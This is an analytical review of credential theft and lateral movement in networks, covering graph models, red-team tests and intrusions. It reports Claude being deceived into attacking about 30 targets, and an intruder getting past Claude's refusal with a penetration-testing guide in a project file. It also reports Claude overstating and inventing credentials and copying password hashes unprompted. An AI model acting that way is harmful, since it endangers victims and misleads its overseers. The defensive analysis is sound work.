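Andy Robbins said in *BloodHound*, a talk from October 2017, that Microsoft never turned Heat-ray into a product. Meanwhile, penetration testers were following the same chains by hand. In SpecterOps' *Episode 13* (2026), a podcast with BloodHound's creators, Will Schroeder recalls that he and his colleagues spent days or weeks assembling routes of eight or ten steps through networks of tens or hundreds of thousands of systems and users. Robbins described the problem to a friend, who told him that graph theory had solved it long ago.

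The result was BloodHound, a free tool that Robbins, Schroeder and Rohan Vazarkar released in August 2016. *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (Robbins and Vazarkar, 2016) explains the idea with three people. Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer, and Steve is an administrator on Mary's. Bob can take Steve's credentials from Steve's computer, so he is effectively an administrator on Mary's computer too, though probably nobody intended this.

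The first version had three kinds of point (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of link (group membership, administrator rights and current login sessions). Sessions again correspond to the *stores* relation, and administrator rights to the *opens* relation. An intruder could build most of this graph from any ordinary account, because Windows networks let every logged-in user look up who administered each machine and who was using it. Microsoft has since restricted some of those lookups. Robbins recalled that the tool cut two and a half weeks of work to an hour. This is plausible given what the tool replaced, but nobody appears to have measured it.

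BloodHound's creators stress that the routes existed before the tool did. Robbins also recalls that testers once barely needed a map, because companies so often used the same local administrator password across machines. After Microsoft offered a tool that gave each machine its own password, finding a route took more thought.

The original map covered logins but not passwords stored in files. Crandell (2025), in *Taming the Attack Graph*, released an extension that adds stored secrets. This followed an authorised test in which his team obtained a GitHub token with administrator rights over an organisation. The token let them read the alerts from GitHub's secret scanner, which warns developers when they have published a credential in their code. Each alert included the credential in plain text. The organisation had dealt with many of the alerts, but some of the credentials still worked, and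 the team tried the Google Cloud ones until one gave them the access they needed.

Crandell uses a colleague's term, "credential watering hole", for a place that stores credentials for many systems. Examples include password vaults, shared folders, wikis and software build systems. In a credential graph, each of these is a single point with many *stores* links, so an account that can read one may be more valuable than its own rights suggest.

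### Login records from Los Alamos

Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, built a graph from records of actual logins instead of administrator rights, which show what accounts could open. The records cover nine months at Los Alamos National Laboratory and include 708 million successful logins by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers. They link a user to a computer if the user logged in there, and they assume that each login may leave a credential behind. Each link therefore represents both *stores* and *opens*, and runs in both directions. Everything an intruder can reach is then one connected component, a part of the graph where a chain of links joins every point to every other.

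The analysis focused on two ten-hour working days because Kerberos tickets at the laboratory expire after ten hours. On the first day, 8,272 users logged in to 9,857 computers. About 90% of the computers had a single user, while a few had more than a thousand.

The main experiment tested the effect of limiting each computer to the *d* most recent credentials. Lower limits made the largest component much smaller, but there was no sudden drop in size at any particular limit. Shrinking it to less than a tenth of its unrestricted size required a limit of two credentials per computer, which Hagberg and colleagues think impractical. They then also limited the number of computers on which each user could be logged in at once. The largest component contained 1,476 computers when both limits were five and 26 when both were three.

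Probability theory predicts a sudden change of this kind. Suppose each of *n* computers stores the credentials of *d* users, picked at random from *m*. The important quantity is

*c* = *d*(*d* − 1)*n*/*m*

An intruder who arrives at a computer with one credential finds *d* − 1 others there. Each user's credentials sit on about *dn*/*m* computers, so *c* is roughly the number of further computers that each captured computer leads to. If *c* is below 1, the largest component almost certainly grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, while above 1 it almost certainly contains a fixed share of the network. Hagberg and colleagues chose *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 10,000 to roughly match the laboratory's busier computers. With those values, *c* is 0.6 at three credentials per computer and 1.2 at four.

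The theorem assumes that users are similar, but in the first experiment a few users logged in to very many computers. Their logins kept the network connected even when each computer stored few credentials, so the experiment showed no threshold.

The graph understates an intruder's reach by leaving out every computer that a user could have logged in to but didn't that day. It also overstates that reach in places, because it counts logins that leave nothing worth stealing, such as those that use only a Kerberos service ticket. According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a later release of Los Alamos data is now the standard test bed for detecting lateral movement from login records.

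### How much a careful reader changes

The studies above assume an intruder who finds every credential on every machine. The following estimate, an illustration made for this reference with invented numbers, drops that assumption. Suppose that each machine stores *s* working credentials on average, that each credential opens *k* new machines, and that the reader notices a fraction *r* of the credentials. Each machine then leads to an average of

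μ = *r* · *s* · *k*

further machines. The first machine leads to μ others, those lead to μ² more, and so on. If μ is below 1, the sum 1 + μ + μ² + … comes to 1/(1 − μ).

Let *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 4 in a fixed network with fixed secrets. A reader who notices 40% of the credentials has μ = 0.8 and reaches 5 machines on average, including the first. The average rises to 10 at 45% and 50 at 49%. At 60%, μ = 1.2 and the sum grows without limit, so the model gives no finite average.

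Individual attempts vary widely around these averages. Suppose that half the machines store one working credential and the other half store none. The reader who notices 60% of credentials finds nothing on the first machine 70% of the time and goes no further. Only about 12% of attempts continue indefinitely. For a reader who misses nothing, μ is 2 and the share rises to about 46%.

This is the main reason to expect a tireless reader to matter. A person who has opened two hundred dull configuration files may skim the next one. Software that reads the last file as carefully as the first could have a higher *r*, and near the threshold a modest increase in *r* has a very large effect. Experiments are needed to establish whether current agents notice more than people do.

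However thorough the reader is, μ can't exceed *s* · *k*. If only one machine in five stores a working credential and each credential opens four machines, even a perfect reader has μ = 0.8 and reaches five machines on average. In this model, an owner can prevent runaway growth by getting *s* · *k* below 1, without knowing anything about the reader.

### Where the estimate fails

Because a real network has a limited number of machines, more of the credentials an intruder finds open places he has already been as his reach grows, so *k* falls. Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006) saw something similar in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* when they followed the lists of known servers that SSH keeps for each user. From a typical machine, the lists led to more than a hundred others by the second step and to thousands by the third. Growth then slowed because the researchers had reached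 the edge of their data. The lists recorded addresses that people had contacted, and the study did not establish that a stolen credential would have worked at each one.

Clustered rights cause a larger error and can make the estimate badly wrong even in a big network. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) mapped a real Windows network of 3,389 machines, after merging similar ones. Using only the local administrator accounts on each machine, an intruder could go directly from an average machine to 2.6 others. However many steps the intruder took, the average machine led to only 2.9 others in total, even though the model assumes the intruder finds every credential. With μ = 2.6, the branching estimate instead predicts runaway growth. Two machines accepted logins from 1,853 others each, so about two-fifths of all the links led to those two machines.

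Powell then added the credentials that administrators leave behind when they log in to other people's machines. Only about a tenth of the machines held any, but the average number of direct links rose to 152 and the average reach to 373 machines. Schechter and colleagues found similar concentration among SSH users, where 5% of accounts listed more than 75% of all destinations. An average such as *s* · *k* is a poor guide to networks like these, because an intruder's prospects depend mostly on whether he finds one of the few accounts with very wide access.

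The estimate also leaves out detection. In a further model, Powell assumes that each new login has a 10% chance of being discovered and that discovery ends the attack. An intruder then has a 66% chance of making the four logins needed to reach five machines, and about three chances in 100,000 of making the 99 needed to reach a hundred. Real detectors are less reliable than a fixed percentage suggests, and *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) notes that those that look for unusual logins still raise many false alarms. Still, reading more carefully does not hide a login. Careful reading may help an intruder who wants one particular file, because he can choose a short route and doesn't need μ above 1.

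Finally, *s* counts only credentials that still work, and many stop working quickly. The Los Alamos tickets lasted ten hours unless renewed. An intruder who takes two days to examine a machine may find only expired tickets where software that reads it within minutes would find live ones. Speed can therefore raise *s*, just as thoroughness raises *r*. Speed matters much less for a password in a script, which usually works until somebody changes it.

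## Case reports of intruders working by hand and intruders directing AI agents

Unlike credential graphs, which show routes an intruder could take, reports of real intrusions describe the routes intruders took and sometimes where a password failed to work. In the four cases below, a person working by hand broke into Uber, a self-spreading program called NotPetya stole passwords without human help, and people directed AI agents in an espionage campaign and in a breach of Mexican government systems.

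### Uber, 2022

The intruder who broke into Uber probably bought a contractor's corporate password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's own device had exposed it, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022). Uber also required the contractor to approve each login attempt, so the intruder kept trying until the contractor accepted a request.

The accounts agree that the intruder started with one person's login, but the person who claimed responsibility gave a different explanation of how he got it. According to the security firm HALOCK, he told *The New York Times* that he was 18 and that he had texted an Uber employee, pretending to be from corporate IT, and persuaded the employee to reveal a password.

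His own claims are the main evidence for what he found next. In messages that circulated among security researchers at the time, he reportedly said he had found a script on a shared network drive that contained an administrator's username and password. Those credentials opened Uber's password vault, where a company keeps the credentials for its most powerful accounts. He said he had taken secrets from it for Uber's Windows domain, login services, Amazon cloud accounts and Google office software.

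If this is true, Uber kept its strongest credentials in a protected vault but left a credential for that vault in a script in a shared folder. The vault would be a "credential watering hole" of the kind Crandell describes, and anyone who could open the folder could use the script to get into it.

Uber said in its statement that the intruder went on to access several other employees' accounts, which eventually gave him elevated permissions in tools including Slack and G-Suite. The statement doesn't mention a script or a vault, so it neither confirms nor denies the story. Uber later replaced the keys to many of its internal services, which would make sense if the intruder had taken everything in a vault, but a careful company would probably do this after any similar intrusion. The well-known version of the case, in which one forgotten password gave access to the whole company, therefore depends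 on the word of an intruder who said he had attacked Uber because its security was weak.

According to Uber, the intruder posted a message in a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image. He downloaded Slack messages and information from a tool for managing invoices, and he could open the company's dashboard of reported software bugs. Uber had found no sign that he reached the systems behind its apps or the databases holding card numbers and trip histories, but its investigation was only a few days old. Uber credits its monitoring with catching him quickly, but doesn't make clear whether that happened before he announced himself to the entire staff.

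### NotPetya, 2017

The US and British governments attribute the NotPetya attack to the Russian military. The intruders broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. On 27 June 2017 they gained a foothold in customers' networks by using M.E.Doc's update system to install the NotPetya malware. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying gave victims no practical way to recover their files.

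NotPetya ran a tool much like Mimikatz on machines where it had administrator rights, to take credentials from LSASS process memory. A network administrator's password found there could give it access to hundreds of other machines. NotPetya copied itself to those machines over Windows file sharing and started the copy with standard remote administration tools.

NotPetya could also spread without any credential, using two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, for flaws in Windows file sharing. These worked only on machines without the fix Microsoft had released in March 2017. Many companies had updated their machines after WannaCry, a ransomware worm that used EternalBlue a month before NotPetya and did not steal passwords. The updated machines were protected against WannaCry but would still accept a correct administrator password from NotPetya.

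NotPetya could also combine the two methods, using an exploit to take full control of an unpatched computer and then a password from that computer's memory to get into patched ones. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from the flaws and how much from the passwords. NotPetya also cleared Windows' event logs, which destroyed much of the evidence that could have settled the question.

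NotPetya usually restarted an infected computer within about an hour, after which the computer was unusable and could no longer spread the malware. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine through private links between offices and business partners, though it didn't search the wider internet for victims. The chairman of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, later said that his staff had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. One of Maersk's domain controllers survived, reportedly because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline.

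Automated theft and use of credentials was already very fast in 2017, when NotPetya spread. But NotPetya could take credentials only from places its developers had chosen in advance, so it would have missed a password in a script on a shared drive. The Uber intruder could recognise such a password, but had to read files at human speed. An AI agent that searches files can combine the program's speed with some of a person's ability to understand what the files say.

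### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, such as checking whether a credential was valid.

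Anthropic describes one foothold in some detail. Claude scanned the target, found a flaw that could let an outsider send requests through one of its servers, and wrote an exploit for it. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

After getting inside and receiving a further approval, Claude queried internal services and extracted authentication certificates from configuration files. Programs use these certificates, together with their private keys, to prove their identity to each other. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* classifies this as "credentials in files", the same category as the passwords that earlier intruders found by browsing.

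Claude then tried the harvested credentials on the systems it had discovered and gained access to internal APIs, databases, logging systems and the registries where companies keep their packaged software. It worked out which credential opened which service and what rights each one gave, without a person directing it, in effect mapping a credential graph from the inside by testing the links. It logged in to one database with a harvested credential, copied the password hashes, identified the accounts with high privileges and created a new account so that the intruders could return.

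Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. Their role in decisions about credentials is less clear. According to one passage of the report, people authorised the use of harvested credentials for lateral movement. According to another, Claude tested credentials autonomously, and people reviewed the harvest and authorised access only to particularly sensitive systems. Testing a credential on a live system means logging in to it, so if Claude tested first, the person who reviewed the results was approving continued use of access that Claude already had.

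Claude also frequently overstated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how many credentials failed, or which ones Claude invented and which were real but expired. The distinction matters because a human intruder is just as likely to pick up an expired password, while an invented one is the model's error. Claude could have caught many of these errors itself, since it had the tools to test a login.

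Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Banning a Claude account stops the intruders from using the agent through it, but doesn't change the victim's passwords or delete the extra account in the victim's database. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted, so some of these intrusions may have continued without Claude.

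### The breach of Mexican government systems

A few months later an intruder used similar methods against Mexican public bodies and left much better records. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found material from the operation exposed on the internet, including long conversations with Claude. ATT&CK lists the case as campaign C0064. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's technical report, the campaign affected nine organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

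The intruder gained his foothold at the federal tax authority through a public-facing server. He told Claude that he was looking for bugs in return for a reward, but Claude objected when his rules included deleting logs. It replied that in legitimate work of this kind "you don't need to hide your actions", according to a transcript quoted in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). He then stopped arguing and gave it a long guide to penetration testing. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) says he put the guide in a project file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, so he didn't have to persuade it again. About 40 minutes after its first refusal, Claude was running commands on a live government server.

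MITRE ATT&CK records that the intruder then told Claude Code to try to search for credentials through a web shell, a small program planted on a web server that lets an outsider run commands there. Such a search could have read only what the web server's account had permission to read. In at least one case, Claude got past this kind of limit and gained root access by altering a script that a scheduled job ran and that the intruder's account could change.

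In a second, much broader search, a custom program gathered configurations, credentials and SSH keys from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis. The model produced 2,597 structured reports. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told Claims Journal that the operator learned from such reports which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. The intruder fed the results into new Claude sessions.

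At Mexico City's civil registry, Claude gained root on a server and then copied the file of password hashes without a prompt to do so, according to Check Point Research. This is the closest any of these four cases comes to an agent taking secrets on its own initiative. However, the step was consistent with the guide in the project file, so the intruder had supplied the aim even if he hadn't asked for that particular file.

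SOCRadar attributes part of the lateral movement to stolen and reused credentials, though it doesn't show which password gave access to which server. The intruder obtained credentials for the tax authority's whole domain and compromised the system that manages logins for the state government of Tamaulipas. He also took about 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords from Michoacán's government. He gained enough access at the tax authority to build a service that pulled taxpayers' records from live systems, and he used it to forge tax certificates.

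The intruder got much less from the water utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude, while exploring the utility's office network, found a server that connected that network to the industrial equipment, though nobody had told it to look for one. Claude recognised the server's importance, saw that a single password protected it, and read the manufacturer's documentation. It compiled a list of default and utility-specific passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the industrial systems.

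These were guesses, although some may have drawn on what Claude had learned about the utility. The agent could identify the target and research it within hours, but it didn't find the right secret and couldn't get past an ordinary password prompt. SOCRadar says the utility also resisted lateral movement because of better patching and maintenance, tighter handling of credentials and a Windows setting that protects file-sharing traffic from tampering. Anthropic and OpenAI eventually banned the intruder's accounts.

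### What changed when agents did the searching

The clearest change was how much work one person could direct. In the Mexican campaign, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands across 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Gambit attributes around three-quarters of the remote commands to Claude Code. Before the campaign, the intruder had also prepared a list of approved command patterns, which presumably saved him from approving each step. Approval prompts are a safeguard for users who want to restrain an agent, so they do little when the user is the intruder.

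Speed improved most in work that used to require a person's attention. Dragos examined more than 350 items from the water utility intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and concluded that Claude had cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours. One program that Claude wrote and kept revising had 49 modules, including some for harvesting credentials and automating lateral movement. The evidence for a speedup is convincing, but its size is uncertain because nobody attacked the same network by hand, so Dragos relied on general experience of manual operations for its comparison. Neither campaign spread as fast as NotPetya, which could spread without any analysis of the network it was in.

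Breadth may matter more than speed for finding credentials. A human intruder with access to 305 servers would probably have examined the promising ones and skipped the rest. GPT-4.1 produced an average of more than eight reports per server. Reading everything should raise *r*, the share of working credentials that the reader notices. But these figures measure how much the model read and wrote, not what share of the credentials it noticed or how many of its suggestions worked.

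Intruders can collect secrets in bulk without a language model. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an operation that took credentials from tens of thousands of .env files, where programs keep their settings and keys. A conventional scanner broke into the servers and collected the credentials. The operator used Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, to troubleshoot and refine the pipeline, and Check Point adds that the agents also helped pick out the most valuable access. Many of the stolen keys were for AI services. Such a key lets an intruder run a model under someone else's account, which makes the intruder harder to ban.

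Agents also reduced the knowledge an intruder needed, though it is harder to judge by how much. Dragos saw no sign that the person behind the Mexican campaign understood industrial control systems, and SOCRadar notes that he asked the AI to explain unfamiliar systems as he went. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies with the help of AI agents. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

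That conclusion seems too strong for these two campaigns. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group that built its own framework for coordinating agents, and the Mexican intruder prepared for weeks and knew how to get around a refusal. Copying a password out of a script also takes little skill. The agents helped more with the next step, working out what an unfamiliar credential is for and where it might be accepted.

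Errors were common but rarely stopped an intrusion. In a related campaign in April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched intruders at a Mexican transport organisation fail repeatedly to copy the Windows password databases. The intruders worked through a series of numbered scripts until they found a method that worked. Unit 42 thinks that language models wrote the workarounds, partly because it found a chat interface for such models on the intruders' server. Repeated failures give a defender more chances to notice an intrusion, but only if someone is watching for one. The errors in the GTG-1002 campaign came from models available in September 2025, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes now.

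The agents still found the kinds of secrets that human intruders had been taking for years: certificates in configuration files, SSH keys in home folders and password hashes in the usual databases. Dragos saw no new techniques. A credential still had to be readable, valid and accepted by a system the intruder could reach. People also still chose the goals, whereas no person directed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

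### What case reports cannot show

Case reports are a poor guide to how often a search for credentials succeeds, because failed searches seldom become public. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions, but it describes credential work only where Claude got in. At the other targets, Claude may never have gained a foothold, or it may have gained one and found no useful secrets, which would be valuable evidence about defences. A company that stops an intruder at the first machine rarely has a reason to publish an account of it, and it may not know which precaution worked.

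The way cases are discovered also distorts the sample. Check Point notes that the AI-assisted operations in its digest were discovered because the intruders made mistakes or because an AI company was monitoring its own service. None were discovered through the victims' controls. The Mexican intruder, the Bissa operator and the people Unit 42 tracked all left servers exposed to the internet. A careful intruder who runs a model on his own hardware would not be discovered in either of these ways. The known cases may therefore make AI-assisted intruders look more careless and more dependent on commercial models such as Claude than they are.

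Victims choose what to disclose about a breach. Uber did not mention the alleged script in its statement, perhaps because the story was false or embarrassing, or because the investigation was unfinished. In Mexico, the national electoral institute told Claims Journal that it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco denied being breached. Gambit says the intruder took 13,800 voter card records from the institute and reached 37 database servers in Jalisco. Each denial could mean that no breach happened or that the organisation failed to notice it.

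Security companies have commercial reasons for publishing. Gambit released its first findings on the same day that it announced $61 million in funding, and SOCRadar and Dragos sell products or services for the kinds of threat they describe. This doesn't make their evidence false, and Dragos played down one danger by saying it had not seen AI agents autonomously disrupt industrial systems. But a company that sells defences against AI-assisted attacks has little reason to emphasise the parts of a campaign that didn't involve AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the intruder breached several of the Mexican victims by hand. The headline totals of stolen records don't separate those victims from the rest, so they overstate what the agents contributed.

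When an AI company reports misuse, it also advertises the power of its models and the quality of its monitoring. Anthropic could see everything the GTG-1002 operators asked of Claude but little of what they did elsewhere. Its report included no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let outsiders look for the same intruder. Check Point says independent researchers disputed the report for that reason. In the Mexican case, OpenAI said that its tools had refused the intruder's attempts to violate its policies, but Gambit recovered thousands of reports that GPT-4.1 had written from stolen data. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognised as attempts at misuse.

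Several accounts of the same intrusion can also look like independent confirmation even when they share a source. ATT&CK's page on the GTG-1002 campaign cites Anthropic's report for every technique it lists, and MITRE says that campaign entries cover only techniques that appear in public reporting. Most coverage of the Mexican breach goes back to Gambit, yet Check Point and SOCRadar describe a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* refers to a small group. Dragos adds more because its analysts examined the recovered scripts themselves, but they did so only for the water utility and only after Gambit asked for their help.

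Even a complete and honest report would lack the most important comparison, because nobody knows how far the Mexican intruder would have got without Claude, or how many of the same credentials he would have found by reading the files himself. We can't tell from the victims he breached by hand, since he may have worked that way where getting in was easy or where Claude had refused to help.

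## Authorised tests and incident statistics

Authorised tests are better than case reports for judging how often found credentials matter, because testers also report what failed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments, in which its staff imitate a hostile state by breaking into an organisation and trying to reach its most sensitive systems. CISA's published accounts of these assessments cover few organisations, but they often include where each credential was, what it opened and whether anybody noticed.

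### A network that kept passwords off its shared drives

In 2022 a CISA team spent three months attacking a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. CISA describes the test in *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) and says the organisation had a mature approach to security.

The team got in by persuading employees to run malicious files. One employee's ordinary account also had administrator rights on a SharePoint server. The team took a password hash from that server's process memory and used it in a further attack to capture a ticket belonging to the domain controller. The ticket let the team copy the hash of the KRBTGT account, whose password the organisation had not changed for over a decade. With that hash, the team could make tickets for any account in the domain, and it had not yet needed a password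 stored in a file.

The team found most of its other credentials while working towards two sensitive systems.

| Where the secret was | What it was | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory on an administrator's workstation | The key to a password manager's database | Internal websites, firewalls, remote-access gateways and a second password database |
| Scripts on the server that manages employees' devices | A program account's password | Root access to managed workstations, after the team gave the account more rights |
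| Shell history on an engineer's workstation | Apparent SSH passwords, typed in the wrong place | Nothing; the login failed for unknown reasons |
| Text file on another workstation | The user's passwords | The user's workstation account, after some guessing |
| Shell history on the same workstation | Possible passwords, with the SSH commands they went with | Nothing; the server asked for a second factor |

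The password in the scripts did not work at first because the management system's website sent the team to a separate login page. The team got around this by changing the account's rights in the system's database, which it could already access.

The passwords in the text file followed a pattern, which made the one the team still had to crack easier to guess. The team also recorded a user's typing during a compulsory password change and saw that only the last character was different. An expired password in an old file may therefore still help an intruder guess the current one.

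The team found no useful credentials on open file shares and could not crack any of the hashes it took from 610 service accounts. CISA says both failures slowed the team down. The team did not reach either sensitive system, because a request for a second factor stopped it at one and it ran out of time at the other.

The defenders noticed none of this. In a second phase, the team took 13 actions meant to provoke a response, and most got none. Defenders did isolate a machine that was collecting information about the whole domain. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

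### One shared folder with keys to hundreds of servers

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test in which the team relied far more on credentials found in files. The team got in through a web shell on a public Linux server. The shell was probably left over from an earlier security exercise. The web server's account had excessive rights, which the team used to become root.

Root access to this server exposed the files of hundreds of Linux users, because the server was connected to a network share that held their home folders. By default, such a share gives root on a connected machine only the permissions of an unprivileged user. The organisation had turned that protection off to accommodate a few old systems, so root on any connected machine could read every user's files.

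The team obtained 61 private SSH keys, a file containing a working domain password, and a certificate whose private key had no password. Two of the accounts that used the SSH keys had root access to hundreds of servers. On one of the servers it reached, the team found another root key, which gave access to six sensitive systems.

The name of the certificate file, which was in a home folder, suggested which Windows server it belonged to, and the team used the certificate to gain administrator access to that server. There it captured the domain controller's ticket and then copied the KRBTGT hash, as the earlier team had done. Later, the team used credentials from a user's home folder to open a monitoring screen for industrial equipment, but it found no way to control the equipment.

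The share was another source of credentials, though an ordinary user could not have read everything on it, because that required root access. But the organisation also appeared to keep some passwords in the description fields of its Windows accounts, where every domain user could read them.

The defenders did better than those in 2022, although they had help from CISA. Their security software stopped the team's first phishing attempt and raised an alert that nobody read. After CISA told the organisation about the web shell, its staff began to hunt for the team and, over several weeks, cut it back to four machines. They found one of the most valuable compromises because somebody was using the root key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. They had to check each Linux machine by hand because there was no central system for managing identities, and they missed the team's activity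 on Windows machines. Eventually they agreed to watch without intervening so that the test could continue.

This is evidence that defenders can catch the use of a valid key, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because a warning from the intruders prompted the search.

CISA (2024) reports that, in an early 2023 test of a federal agency, its team took over one part of the network but could not get from there into another because it had no credentials for it. The team got into the second part separately, found unsecured administrator credentials there, and could then move freely.

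### Two simultaneous tests and a hunt

CISA's newest published tests come close to a controlled comparison. Its teams attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Organisation A works in government services and Organisation B in water.

At A, the team got in with the help of a web application that still had its default passwords, then gained higher privileges through a badly configured certificate system. It reached three sensitive business systems using credentials stored in plain text, including database passwords in configuration files and Amazon cloud access keys that never expired. A's security software raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them. Staff dismissed one genuine alert because they could not work out who owned the server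 it came from.

At organisation B, three employees ran the red team's malicious files. Security staff isolated their workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which ended the intrusion (eWeek, *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). To find out what would have happened otherwise, B's IT staff ran the team's software on a machine without special privileges. From there, the team found a service account's plaintext password in a configuration file. The account had excessive rights over a domain controller, and the team used them to copy the KRBTGT secret.

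The comparison suggests that an organisation can have good monitoring without good credential storage, as B did. An intruder who avoided B's alerts for long enough would have found the same sort of password that A had left exposed. This should worry organisations that give agents access to their machines, because B's staff detected malicious files, and a legitimate agent can read a configuration file without running any malicious files.

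In July 2025 CISA and the US Coast Guard (USCG) reported on a search for intruders in the network of an infrastructure organisation that had invited them to look. They found no intruders, but they did find scripts that created administrator accounts on workstations and contained the passwords for those accounts. The passwords never expired and were the same on many machines.

With the organisation's permission, the analysts took a password from a script, logged in to a workstation and connected from there to another. The account had administrator rights on many workstations, but not on servers. Anyone who could open the script could have done the same without cracking a hash or reading process memory.

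The hunters found no intruder, but this is only weak evidence that there had never been one. Workstations did not send their login records to the central log, and the organisation kept some records too briefly for a thorough search. The hunters also could not look for unusual logins with the shared administrator accounts, which someone using the scripts would have produced.

### What six organisations can establish

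The testers found inadequately protected credentials at all six organisations. If the six had been picked at random, this would be good evidence that most such organisations have the problem. If a fraction *p* of them had it, the chance of finding it in all six would be *p*⁶, which is below 5% when *p* is under about 61%.

The six organisations were not a random sample, so I would disregard the 61%. Some had asked for the assessment, which might make them more careful than average or more worried. CISA also publishes advisories to teach lessons, and a test in which the team found nothing would offer fewer. I would still be surprised if exposed credentials were rare in large networks, given that CISA praised the security of one of the six.

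The credentials' contribution varied more. They gave access to most of the Linux network in the 2024 test and led directly to the domain controller at Organisation B. In 2022 the team had compromised the domain before it found the passwords in scripts and histories, and several of those passwords gave it no further access.

### What CISA's larger sample counts

CISA also runs a shorter, more standard test, the risk and vulnerability assessment, and publishes totals. The latest cover the US government's 2023 fiscal year. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) lists 145 assessments and its announcement of the same results lists 143, a difference too small to matter.

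The best-known figure is that valid accounts made up 41% of successful initial access, ahead of malicious links in emails at 26%. The percentages for initial access add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the successes. They don't show that valid accounts worked at 41% of the organisations, although CISA calls them success rates across the 145 assessments.

The published percentages imply 327 successes in total, because the share for each named technique matches a whole number out of 327. Valid accounts made up 135 of these, or 41%, but that figure is compatible with two ways of counting. If CISA counted each technique at most once per assessment, valid accounts got its testers into 135 of 145 organisations, or 93%. If it counted every login separately, all 135 could have come from far fewer organisations.

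The same calculation gives 693 successes for techniques that obtain credentials, or nearly five per assessment. CISA names ten of these techniques, including finding credentials in files, finding them in the registry, cracking passwords and intercepting network traffic. The most successful of the ten worked 104 times, so finding credentials in files worked in at most 104 of the 145 assessments, or 72%, and possibly in far fewer. This limit is somewhat uncertain because the smaller entries in the list include web shells and other methods of keeping access, which suggests that CISA mixed up two of its lists.

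A larger sample would not fix this. The NSA and CISA drew on their tests, hunts and incident responses to list the ten most common misconfigurations in large organisations, but the list doesn't give the share of networks that have each one.

### Stolen on the way in, or found once inside

The 41% figure is also limited to how testers got in. It excludes any credentials they found afterwards, which are the subject of this report.

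"Valid accounts" is a broad category even for entry. According to The Record, it covers default passwords, stolen administrator accounts and former employees' accounts that nobody removed. A default password printed in a manual isn't stolen or found on the victim's machines, yet headline writers can easily describe all three as stolen credentials. Cybersecurity Dive reported the same figure as attackers using valid accounts in two of every five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure, although the intruders in the sample were government testers.

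Most commercial statistics have the same limitation, in that they cover how intruders got in but not what happened next. Two of the best-known annual reports, Mandiant's *M-Trends* and Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, sort intrusions by how they began, with stolen or abused credentials as one category. A separate problem is that Mandiant sells incident response, so its sample consists of organisations that needed its help and may not represent others.

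Either of the two quantities can be larger than the other. NotPetya entered through an accounting program's updates, so it adds nothing to a count of intrusions that began with stolen credentials, even though it spread using passwords taken from memory. The 2022 and 2024 red-team tests would add nothing either. An intruder who buys an employee's password and copies that employee's mailbox adds one to the count without finding any more credentials. The Uber intrusion would count once, for the contractor's password, whether or not the story about the administrator's password in a script is true.

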